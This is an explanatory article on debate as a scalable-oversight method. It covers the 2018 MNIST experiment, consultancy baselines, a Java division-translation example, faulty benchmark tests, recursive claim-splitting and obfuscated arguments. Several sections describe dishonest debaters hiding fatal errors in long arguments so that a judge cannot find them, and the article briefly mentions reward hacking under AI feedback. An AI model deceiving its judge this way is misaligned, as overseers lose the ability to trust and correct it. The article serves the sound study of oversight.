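# When debate between AI systems helps a weaker judge: answers that can be checked and answers that cannot

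## What debate is meant to do and what counts as a check

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Two systems argue over the answer to a question, and a weaker judge, which may be a person or a smaller model, decides which is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the idea. Debate is part of scalable oversight, a field that looks for ways to keep supervision accurate as AI systems surpass their supervisors.

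Developers train language models partly through rewards. A person or an automated system scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This works only if the scorer can tell good answers from bad ones. Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how hard they are for a person to supervise. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as classifying an image, and the system learns by imitation. For others, such as a robot doing a backflip, a person cannot perform the task but can recognise when it goes well. On harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice, and the score then rewards whatever looks right. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on the state of the field, gives the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experimentation. A reader who does not understand the science cannot say how to improve the report,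 or even whether it is correct.

In a debate, a second AI system looks for flaws in the first system's answer that the judge might miss. Its objections may also be wrong in ways the judge cannot see, so the first system can respond, and the exchange continues until it reaches a question the judge can decide.

### One round of debate

In the simplest version a round goes like this:

1. Both systems receive the question.
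2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The systems take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and names a winner.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, and training pushes each system to win more often.

The debaters' reward depends only on the verdict, not on whether they are correct, because debate is meant for situations in which nobody knows the correct answer. The judge follows an instruction such as "pick whoever said the most useful true thing", and in the 2018 scheme it earns no reward. Some later designs train the judge as well. Bowman's *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes one in which debaters earn reward from the judge's confidence in their answers, while the judge gets feedback on its correctness in a training domain. After training, a user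 can take the answer from step 2 without running the debate, if training succeeded.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the choice of a holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement may reverse the judge's opinion, so feeling certain is not a good reason for the judge to stop the debate. The debate ends when the side that is behind has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge does not have to consider everything else about the two places, such as their beaches or February weather, which keeps its work small. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) analyses how few bits of a transcript a judge has to inspect. In theory, with perfect players, debate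 lets a judge limited to quick checks settle questions far harder than it could answer alone.

Debate rests on an assumption that Irving and colleagues state as their central claim: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." One reason to believe it is that a liar has to keep the story consistent with everything the opponent might bring up, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. A system that expects a competent opponent would then do best by telling the truth. But the judge decides what counts as a refutation, and Irving and colleagues list several worries. The judge may already believe the falsehood and refuse to give it up. The refutation may need concepts the judge does not have. Some conclusions also rest on many weak pieces of evidence taken together, whereas a debate follows one line of argument at a time. Later in 2018, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*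 raised the question of whether the assumption holds beyond statements that are easy to fact-check, and most experiments since then bear on that question.

### The experiment with handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues tested the idea with pictures because language models in 2018 could not argue well enough. They also needed debaters stronger than the judge, at a time when most AI systems were weaker than people. They therefore let the debaters see something the judge could not, replacing "thinks better" with "knows more", in their words. Many later experiments have made the same substitution. Its drawback is that passing on information helps a judge who lacks it, but not one who already has all the information and cannot think it through.

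Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network they had already trained to recognise a digit from only four or six of its lit pixels, picked at random. Two debaters saw the whole picture. One named the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels to the judge. They could choose pixels to mislead but could not fake them. The judge then picked whichever of the two digits it scored higher. The debaters had no training for this. A search program chose their moves by playing through thousands of possible continuations.

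With six random pixels, the judge alone named the right digit 59.4% of the time. With a debate, it sided with the honest player on 88.9% of pictures. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

These gains look larger than they are, because the lone judge chose among ten digits and the judge of a debate between two. The experimenters partly offset this by playing out all nine possible lies for each picture and counting it as a loss for the honest player if any lie worked. Irving and colleagues also ran a version that is easier to compare with the lone judge, in which the liar does not commit to a digit and wins if the judge settles on any of the nine wrong ones. The honest player won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four, so the gain over the lone judge was about half as large with six pixels and about a third as large with four.

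The liar succeeded mostly by claiming that a digit was an 8 or a 9, for example by passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that debaters could reveal only lit pixels. Under that rule, an honest player could not disprove an 8 by revealing a dark pixel where an 8 would have a stroke.

The experiment also has no condition in which a single party picks the pixels. Well-chosen pixels presumably help the judge more than random ones, whoever chooses them, so some of the improvement may not come from having an opponent. Later researchers introduced baselines partly to separate these effects.

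### What debate has to beat

The simplest baseline is direct answering, in which the judge model answers the question without help. If debate does not beat it, the stronger systems have contributed nothing the judge could use. This baseline also accounts for judges who already knew the answer and would do well after any debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, instead account for prior knowledge by asking the same judges what they believe before and after they read the debate. Direct answering needs some care as a baseline when the task is open-ended, because writing a correct program is a different task from judging whether a given program is correct, and a blind guess is far more likely to succeed at judging.

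A lone judge sees the question and a proposed answer, but no argument for or against it. Models used as graders usually work this way. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses the lone judge as one in a series of baselines, all of them one-sided. If a judge that also sees arguments does better than the lone judge, this shows that the arguments help.

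Consultancy adds an advocate, a system that argues for an answer and often takes questions from the judge, but has no opponent. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common practice of training a model on people's ratings. If the raters cannot tell true from false, the model learns to sound truthful. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge. If judges do better with debate than with consultancy, the difference ought to show what the opponent adds.

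Any comparison between debate and consultancy depends on who chooses the consultant's side. Michael and colleagues assign the wrong answer half the time. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes an AI judge that accepted roughly 90% of whatever a consultant argued. With assigned sides, a judge like this is right half the time, because it accepts 90% of true answers and 90% of false ones. If the consultant instead argues for the answer it believes, and is right on 84% of questions, the same judge scores about 77% without being any better at telling true from false. So debate can beat assigned consultancy by a wide margin merely because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

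In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that debate beat assigned consultancy on every type of task they tried, though they call consultancy a weak baseline. Compared with direct answering, debate helped most judges when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate brought little or no gain. They also tested open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it prefers, and open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer it prefers and the other opposes it. In open consultancy, judges were about equally convinced whether the consultant was right or wrong. Compared with that, judges in open debate did somewhat worse when the first debater was right and much better when it was wrong. The second effect probably matters more for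 training, because accepting a wrong answer teaches the system to repeat its mistake.

### Multi-agent debate is a different method

A separate line of research uses "debate" for a procedure in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own and repeat. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, ran this multi-agent debate with three copies of a model over two rounds. Accuracy on arithmetic problems was 67.0% for a single copy, 69.0% for a majority vote and 81.8% for debate. This procedure has no judge and no weaker party. No model wins by exposing an error, and the output is the answer the models end up agreeing on.

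Later work has found less benefit from this kind of debate. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared several versions with a majority vote among five copies that don't communicate. With one small model, the best version of debate averaged 73.8% across the benchmarks, compared with 76.9% for voting and 72.1% for a single copy. To see the paper's explanation, suppose each copy gives the right answer with probability 60%. On average, about 60% of what it reads from its peers will favour the right answer, so its expected belief stays at 60% however many rounds follow. With voting, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the number of copies grows. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that discussion beats voting only slightly on average.

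All of this provides little evidence about debate before a judge. The 60% argument assumes that every participant gives the same weight to every answer it reads, whereas a judge is supposed to inspect the evidence and discount the side that fails that inspection. A gain among equals also doesn't show that a weaker party can supervise a stronger one. Still, citations sometimes mix the two kinds of debate. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026), for example, cites a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues under multi-agent debate, although the two models in that experiment argued before a judge. From here on, "debate" means the kind with a judge. One system, the proposer, gives and defends an answer, and the other, the critic, examines it and may attack it.

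### Three situations called "verifiable"

Researchers often describe a task as verifiable without saying who can verify it. The word covers at least three situations, and the value of a second arguer differs between them.

Sometimes the judge can check an answer directly. A finished sudoku is easy to confirm, and so is a program if the judge has good test inputs with the expected outputs. A judge with a quick check that catches every error doesn't need debate, since running the check takes less time than listening to the arguments. Debate can help only when the check misses some errors or takes too much time or effort to run on every answer. For instance, a faulty program may pass a test suite, and a critic could supply an input on which the program fails.

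In other cases the judge can check a point only after a debater names it. Few readers could certify that a large program has no security holes, but many could confirm a hole once shown the line and an input that exploits it. A short, decisive piece of evidence like this is called a witness. Irving and colleagues describe a version of their picture game for people that depends on the mere threat of a witness. The debaters argue in words about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal a single pixel. If one claims that a certain spot is green and the other does not reveal a pixel there to disprove it, the judge can take the claim as true. A witness can prove an answer wrong, but a critic's silence supports the answer only to the extent that the critic looked hard and was able to find the fault.

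Often only the experimenters can check whether an answer is correct, because they hold the ground truth and keep it from the judge. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* observes that checking the answer to a competition mathematics problem is trivial with the answer key. Without the key, as the essay *Rethinking Verifiability* points out, checking can be nearly as hard as solving the problem. *Rethinking Verifiability* also explains that if the judge already has the full problem and answer, a critique worked out from those two things adds no new information about whether the answer is correct. The critique can still save a judge with limited computing power a great deal of work. This reasoning fails when the critic has read a passage hidden from the judge, because the critique then does add new information.

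Most experiments on debate are of this last kind because researchers can identify a wrong verdict only if they know the right answer, and nobody knows the right answers to the questions debate is meant for. Researchers therefore use questions with known answers and choose a judge who cannot work them out alone. Such designs are usually called sandwiching, because the system under supervision sits between a non-expert and an expert whose performance serves as the standard. Elasky and colleagues chose programming and logic tasks so that they could audit the judge's verdicts.

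The drawback is that debate gets measured where it is least needed. Applying the results to research plans or policy reports assumes that they transfer, which Elasky and colleagues call a hypothesis. Hard-to-verify tasks may also differ too much from one another for a single answer about transfer to cover them all. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify with dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. A result could well carry over to tasks where checking just takes a lot of work, but fail to carry over to tasks where people disagree about what a good answer is.

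Two training methods recur below, and they differ in where the reward comes from. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the reward comes from a model's judgement. *Constitutional AI* (2022) used RLAIF to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harmlessness. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic check, such as comparing a final answer with the answer key. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the term for a method that replaces the learned reward model with such a check.

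Debate is meant to improve the first of these for tasks where the second is unavailable. The hope is that a critic will make it harder for the system in training to earn reward by fooling its judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, test this on mathematics problems whose answers they know. In the debate runs, they keep those answers out of the training and use them only to measure the results. They treat RLVR as an approximate ceiling on performance. They acknowledge that the setup is artificial, since anyone who had such labels would train on them.

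## A program translation that can be run

Suppose a company asks a model to translate an old Java program into Python. One function takes two whole numbers, `a` and `b`, and returns `a / b`, which in Java is also a whole number. The model, as proposer, translates this as `a // b`, since `//` is Python's operator for whole-number division. For 7 and 2, both versions return 3. For -7 and 2, Java returns -3 and Python returns -4, because Java drops the fraction from -3.5 while Python rounds down.

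So the translation is wrong, assuming the company wants the Python program to behave as the Java program did. The fault is easy to miss because the two languages round differently only when exactly one of the numbers is negative and the division leaves a remainder. The translation would pass a test suite with only non-negative inputs. It would also pass one whose only negative case is -8 divided by 2, because both languages return -4.

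Translation is convenient to check because the Java original supplies the right output for any input, so a judge can compare what the two programs do. Comparing the Python text with a model answer would not help much. *Enhancing LLM Performance Through Debate* (Chun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that code has many valid translations, while a subtle error of meaning can make one fail.

### One input is enough to refute

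The critic claims that the translation fails on (-7, 2), which is about as short as a witness can be. The judge runs both programs on that pair, sees -3 and -4, and rejects the translation. The judge doesn't have to trust the critic or know how either language rounds, and the proposer has no reply.

Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, define a counterexample to a claim of the form "every input x that meets the conditions H also has the property P" as an input for which H(x) is true and P(x) is false. Here H requires two 32-bit integers, which is what the Java function accepts, with the second not zero. P requires that both programs return the same number. The judge therefore has to check the input as well as the outputs. If the critic names (7, 0), the Python version crashes, but so does the Java version, and the pair does not meet H.

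The critic doesn't need to predict the outputs correctly. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) build a system that looks for inputs on which a given contest program fails. The model proposes only the input, and a program already known to be correct produces the expected output, so the verdict doesn't depend on the model's arithmetic.

Running the input also protects a correct translation from a false accusation. Suppose the proposer repairs the function by dividing the absolute values and then restoring the sign, and the critic insists that it still fails on (-7, 2). The judge runs both programs on that input, gets -3 from each, and rejects the accusation, however well the critic argued for it. This shows only that the programs agree on that input. If the critic had accused the original, faulty translation of failing on (-8, 2), the judge would have rejected that accusation too,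 even though the translation was wrong.

Correctness is a claim about all inputs, so one failing input refutes it, but passing tests prove it only if they cover every input. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take more than 580 years. If a function accepts text or lists of any length, no finite set of tests can cover every input. A formal proof can, but it shows only that the program meets a written specification, which may itself have gaps. *VeriContest* (2026) describes such a gap in the specification for a task whose answer is a pair of positions in a list. The specification didn't require each position to be either non-negative or -1, so it accepted the answer [-9, -8].

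### How a fault gets past random tests

In practice, people test a sample of inputs. If 1% of inputs trigger a fault, one random test has a 99% chance of missing it, and 50 independent tests have about a 61% chance (0.99^50) of all missing it. It takes about 300 tests to bring that chance below 5%.

The 1% depends as much on how the tester draws the inputs as on the program. If the tester draws both numbers uniformly from the whole 32-bit range, about half of all pairs expose the division fault, so a handful of tests will almost certainly find it. If the tester draws only non-negative numbers, no test will find the fault.

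Faults that some tests have already missed are harder to find. Sinha and colleagues collected 403 wrong programs from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, favouring those that had passed many tests before failing. They gave a model the problem statement but not the wrong program, had it write a generator of random inputs, and ran the generator for up to a minute. The inputs exposed faults in 58 of the 403 programs (14%).

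Choosing inputs well matters more than having many. In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 candidate programs for each contest problem, ran them on the same inputs and picked the one that agreed most often with the others. On problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, 16 inputs from the official tests led to clearly better picks than 64 random ones. They then trained a model to find an input on which two given programs differ. The reward was 1 for a valid input that separated the programs, 0 for a valid one that did not, and -1 for an invalid one. A critic of a translation has the same task, except that one of the two programs is the original, which can be trusted.

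Some faults can be found without a clever search. *AutoCode* (2025) describes a system that writes tests by listing all small inputs and adding extreme values that may cause overflow. The small inputs alone would expose the faulty division, since integer division of -1 by 2 gives 0 in Java and -1 in Python.

### What the critic adds depends on what the judge can run

A judge with a full test suite needs the critic only for inputs that the suite leaves out, and there are often some. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool that adds generated tests to existing benchmarks. On HumanEval, a popular set of short Python problems, it exposed a significant amount of wrong code that had passed the original tests. Newer suites are better but still accept some wrong programs. Shi and colleagues found that CodeContests+, a collection of contest problems with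 carefully generated tests, rejected 84% to 86% of programs known to be wrong. After they added inputs from their own system, it rejected about 96%. They had aimed those inputs at particular programs that the old tests missed, so the gain on new programs may be smaller.

Debate makes a bigger difference when the judge has no test suite and can run only the input the critic names. The critic then does all the searching for inputs on which the translation fails. If the judge also checks that the input is valid, and both sides agree on what counts as correct, the critic cannot get a correct translation rejected, because a single run refutes each false accusation. The judge can still accept incorrect translations, and how many depends on how often the critic finds a failing input.

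In early 2025, the best models that Sinha and colleagues tried found a counterexample for fewer than 9% of 324 subtly wrong programs, although the strongest could probably have solved nearly half of the underlying problems from scratch. A year later, Shi and colleagues measured a rate of 65% for DeepSeek V3.2, and 24% with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. The two experiments used different programs, so the rise is not purely due to better models.

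These rates determine how much the judge learns when a critic fails to find a witness. Suppose 30% of translations are wrong. If the critic finds a witness for 65% of the wrong ones, about 13% of the remaining translations are wrong. If it finds a witness for only 9%, about 28% of the remaining translations are wrong, so the judge learns almost nothing beyond the original 30% estimate.

A judge that cannot run code is in a much weaker position. The critic says Python returns -4 for (-7, 2), the proposer says it returns -3, and the judge has to know or work out which is true. Models that judge code by reading it are unreliable. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) tested eight of them on 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions, and even the best often misjudged whether the code was correct. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) tested 26 models on harder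 problems and found them much less accurate than earlier benchmarks had suggested. These models are now old, but transcripts published by Elasky and colleagues in 2026 show newer judges making errors that running the code once would have prevented.

In one of those transcripts, the critic correctly pointed out that the program fails on the input 0, where it prints 4 instead of 1. The critic misstated the output as 0, which wouldn't have mattered if the judge could have run the program. The judge made up a special case for 0 that the code didn't contain, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. In another, the critic traced a correct program by hand, skipped a step that lowers a counter, and concluded that the program printed -1 instead of the right answer, 3. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the same trace. Running the program gives 3. A judge can also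 go wrong on its own. One overruled two debaters who had both described a correct program accurately, because it believed that one line would overwrite the end of a list, which the line just above it prevented.

Debate can still help a judge in this position. A program in the same set had to build a tree with a given number of nodes and a given sum of subtree sizes. On its own, the judge traced the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic then argued that the smallest possible sum for n nodes is 2n - 1, but the program rejected only sums below n. The judge worked through a three-node tree by hand, got a sum of 5 when the input specified 3, and rejected the program. The critic directed the judge to the possible error, but the verdict depended on the judge tracing the code correctly.

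*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) also reports a benefit in reviewing real software. A GPT-5 reviewer at OpenAI caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could see the whole code base and run it than when it saw only the proposed change. Because the reviewer gained both abilities at once, the comparison doesn't show how much each one helped.

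### Tests that reject correct programs

The tests discussed so far were incomplete but had correct expected outputs, whereas some tests in CodeContests, the predecessor of CodeContests+, reject correct programs. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) introduced the dataset along with the AlphaCode system, and created new tests by altering existing inputs. Together with some filtering, this cut the rate of false positives (wrong programs marked as correct) from 62% to 4%. But some altered inputs broke the problems' own rules, for instance by including a zero where only positive numbers were allowed. Other tests accepted only one answer when several were valid. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) ran the tests on solutions that the dataset lists as correct, and for 35 of 122 problems some of those solutions failed.

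Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, examined the damage on a larger scale and found that only 67.1% of the 1.18 million generated tests were valid inputs. They also used 1.72 million labelled submissions to measure how many correct programs each test suite accepted and how many wrong ones it rejected. Of the 10,166 problems they studied, more than 4,000 had suites that rejected at least 90% of the wrong programs but also at least 90% of the correct ones. A low rate of false acceptance is therefore evidence of a good suite only if correct programs also pass.

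Models that write their own checks make the same kind of mistake. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write programs that check solutions to 222 tasks. Depending on the model, these checkers rejected 79% to 96% of wrong solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of correct ones. Most of the false rejections the researchers analysed came from checkers that rejected everything. The models had tested their checkers, but often on solutions that rested on the same mistaken assumption as the checker, or without confirming that a correct solution passed.

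The division example shows how this happens. A proposer that mistakenly treats Java's division as rounding down would write -4 as the expected output for (-7, 2). Its wrong translation would then pass the test, and a correct one would fail. A second model that makes the same mistake would not catch the error. Running the Java function would reveal it, but many tasks have no original program to run.

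### What debate transcripts exposed in BigCodeBench

BigCodeBench is a benchmark of 1,140 Python tasks, each with a written description and an average of 5.6 tests. The tests have a reported branch coverage of 99%, which means that together they run nearly every branch at the points where the code can go more than one way. Tests with full branch coverage can still miss a fault. The faulty division function has no branches, so one test with 7 and 2 covers all of it.

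In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported debate experiments that included this benchmark. Judges accepted 90% of wrong answers after a debate, against 30% for a lone judge. They later audited the benchmark with Goyal and attributed the bad result to faults in the task descriptions and tests. For the audit, they ran a debate on every task and gave the transcript to another model, together with the description, the tests and the reference solution. If both sides reason well and still disagree, the task itself may be at fault. The model flagged 646 of the 1,140 tasks. It listed 552 ambiguous descriptions, 358 faulty tests, 243 tests so weak that a trivial program could pass, and some rarer problems. A task could have more than one problem.

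One task description specifies a series covering every day in a range, including the first and last. From 1 to 10 January that makes ten days, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten and the judge accepted them, so the experiment recorded the judge as wrong. Another test required three files in one folder to have the same name, which no file system allows.

Examples like these explain well how a judge can appear to accept wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues also argue that faulty tests let the critic win undeservedly, by truthfully saying that a good program will fail. That is a problem for training, but it would make the judge more likely to reject programs, so it doesn't explain the 90%. Their main experiments use other tasks and don't test either explanation.

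The audit produced a repaired version, BCB+, with changes to 768 tasks. A proposed test was added only if the reference solution passed it. The team also checked ten faults that users had reported publicly, and the audit had independently found nine of them. However, models did most of the flagging, and the team compared their judgements with a stronger model's on only five transcripts. There is also no version of the audit without transcripts, so it is unclear how much the debates added to what a model would have noticed from the description and tests alone.

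Audits that did not use debate have found similar faults. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark built from real software changes, are broken. Some tests enforce details that the instructions never mention, and others let incomplete work pass. Earlier that year, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of problems that models often failed in an older benchmark. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions.

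### Whether to copy an overflow

The repaired division function still differs from the Java original on only one permitted pair of inputs, (-2147483648, -1). The true quotient is 2147483648, one more than the largest number a 32-bit integer can hold. Java wraps around and returns -2147483648. Python's integers have no such limit, so the translation returns 2147483648. A test of a billion random pairs would have only about a one in 18 billion chance of including this pair, but a critic who knows both languages can name it immediately.

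The judge runs the pair and sees two different numbers, as it did with (-7, 2). This time the proposer agrees about both outputs but replies that the Java result was a defect nobody would want to copy. The critic answers that the company asked for a translation, not a correction. The critic is right if the new program has to reproduce old records exactly, and the proposer is right if the company wants correct quotients. Running the programs again cannot settle this, because the sides disagree about what the company intended.

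Such disputes are common in practice. According to Trębacz and colleagues, many of the issues that automated reviewers raise are false alarms or come from misreading what the user wanted. Ambiguity was also the most frequent fault in the BigCodeBench audit. Elasky and colleagues usually fixed it by rewriting the description, and they dropped four tasks that had two reasonable readings with opposite verdicts.

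A critic is still useful here, because without it the judge might never learn that the company has a choice to make. The debaters can then look for evidence of intent, such as a comment in the Java code or another function that relies on the wrapped value. If they find none, the judge would do better to ask the company than to name a winner. If the company answers that the outputs must match on every pair Java accepts, (-2147483648, -1) becomes a witness like any other. The verdict on (-7, 2) also depended on agreement about what the translation was for, but nobody disputed it in that case.

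## How a long argument is narrowed to one checkable step

The critic of the Java translation could win with a single failing input, but most claims that people want an AI system to defend have no such input. A policy report may rest on dozens of smaller claims, which rest on further claims, and the judge has no time to check them all. In the 2018 proposal, the proposer therefore breaks its claim into parts, the critic chooses one to dispute, and they argue about that part. They repeat this until the disputed part is small enough for the judge to check directly.

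### Splitting a claim in half

Irving and colleagues illustrate the method with prime numbers. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 16. The right answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but the proposer says seven. The judge asks for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. These have to add up to seven, so at least one is wrong. The critic picks a half with a wrong count, and the proposer has to split that half in the same way.

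| Range in dispute | Proposer's count | True count | Proposer's counts for the two halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 | 4 and 3 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 | |

After four splits, the proposer has to claim that 15 is prime, and the judge can see that 15 is 3 times 5. The judge has only had to add a few small numbers and test one, without counting any primes. A debate over how many primes are below 2^40 (2^40 is about 1.1 trillion) would take 40 splits.

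Arguments in ordinary language can narrow in a similar way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from code review. The proposer submits a large change to a program, and the critic says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The proposer traces the function on that input, and the critic disputes one step, a call to a library. The proposer cites the library's documentation, and the critic answers that the live system uses a different version of the library. The judge only has to look up the version number and doesn't need to understand the whole change.

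### How hard a question debate can settle

Irving and colleagues used computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them, to work out how much debate could help a weak judge. They modeled the human judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, such a judge can answer the questions in the class called P. If one AI system gives it an answer with evidence, it can also settle the questions in NP, whose answers may be hard to find but are easy to check.

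Adding a critic extends what the judge can decide. The judge runs a program H on the question q, the proposer's statement x and the critic's reply y. The proposer wins if it can find an x that the judge accepts whatever the critic replies, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. By a textbook theorem, every problem in the class PSPACE can be written in this form, with a number of rounds that grows polynomially with the length of the question. A polynomial-time judge can therefore decide any problem in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly.

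PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It may take extremely long, because n bits of memory allow 2^n different states. Examples include perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves, and predicting the state of a simulated system after an exponential number of steps. In a debate about the simulation, the debaters split time instead of a range of numbers. The proposer gives the state at the end and at the halfway point, and the critic says which half contains the error. They then split that half in the same way, and continue until they disagree about a single step.

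This works only if the simulation involves no chance. Otherwise, as Irving and colleagues point out, a dishonest proposer could pick the random outcomes itself. Each step would look plausible even though the end result was extremely unlikely, so the critic would have no wrong step to point to.

The theorem also puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. In the prime-counting game, the critic has to know which half contains the error. If it picks the half that the proposer counted correctly, the proposer can tell the truth from then on and win. The fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes a number of steps roughly equal to the square root of the range. For primes below 2^40, that is about a million steps, which is manageable. For primes below 2^1000, the judge would still have to follow only 1,000 splits, but the critic would need around 2^500 steps, which no computer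 could ever carry out. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" and don't expect practical AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

### Faults that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Both debaters may know that the conclusion is false, but if the argument is long and only a few of its steps are wrong, the honest debater can't say which part to examine.

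They show how to construct one in formal logic. Suppose the proposer wants to defend a false claim F. It picks a statement A that neither side can settle, for instance that a digit of π far beyond any that people have computed is even. Then it makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Together these two claims imply F, which is false. In formal logic, an "if-then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So exactly one of the two claims is false, the second if the digit is even and the first if it is odd. The critic can identify F as false, but without the digit it can only guess which claim is false. The proposer can then defend each claim the same way, using a new unknown statement each time. After ten rounds of splitting, the argument has 1,024 claims at the bottom, and only one is false. A critic that chooses at random at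 each split would reach it in one of every 1,024 debates on average.

A judge would wonder what π had to do with the question, so for ordinary language Barnes and Christiano recommend sub-claims that sound like something an honest debater would say and that have about a 50% chance of being true if the proposer's answer is wrong. As far as they could tell, this worked for all the physics problems they were studying, including one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string. But they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors.

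The judge can't simply distrust every long argument in which a single error would be fatal, because honest arguments often have the same form. The honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano laid out for comparison already had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument worked out. To side with the honest debater, judges would often have needed to be at least 99% confident about a claim at the bottom. An honest critic of an obfuscated argument would say that there must be an error somewhere, though it can't tell where, and a dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument. If the judge accepts this objection, it will reject many sound arguments, and if it dismisses the objection, it will accept many false ones.

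So debate reaches much less than PSPACE when critics have limited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters can only do polynomial-time computations, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which are those with a complete written proof that a checker can verify in polynomial time using random choices. They thought that, in practice, an argument would have to be either short enough for the critic to search all of it or robust enough to fail only if many of its steps were wrong. Both ideas return in later protocols (sets of debate rules).

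Barnes and Christiano also found a simpler trick in these debates, and they did have a remedy for it. A debater could make an ambiguous statement early and later claim whatever meaning suited the part under discussion. With AI debaters, the organisers can save a copy of the system when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has no record of which part of the argument the debate moved on to, so its answer either reveals the flaw or contradicts what the debater said later.

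### Writing out the whole argument

A proposer can hide an error in the parts of its argument that it hasn't yet spelled out. Doubly-efficient debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras published in 2024, is one way to prevent this. The proposer writes out the full argument, down to steps that a human can judge. The critic can check each step and point to one that is wrong, and the judge rules on that step. The method is doubly efficient because neither the judge nor an honest debater needs unlimited computing power.

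Assuming the proposer can write out the whole argument, an honest debater can always win. Honesty is then what game theorists call a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the opponent does.

But the full argument may be enormous. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that in the code-review example, the proposer would have to document how and why every piece of the program works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) note that if each claim splits into q parts and this happens d times, the human has to answer only one question, but the debaters' work grows in proportion to q^d. Splitting claims into 99 parts three times produces 99^3 = 970,299 claims at the lowest level.

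*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes cases in which the version of an argument that an AI could judge is quite short, but the version that a human could judge is too long for the AI even to write down. Using the short version as a guide and expanding only the disputed part would avoid writing out the whole long version, but it requires splitting the argument again, which brings the risk of obfuscation.

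### Putting probabilities on the parts

In 2025 the same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate, in which the proposer (the "prover") still divides its claim into parts. The critic (the "estimator") now only has to state how likely each part is to be true, rather than find the false one. The proposer then chooses a part and says whether the critic's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part.

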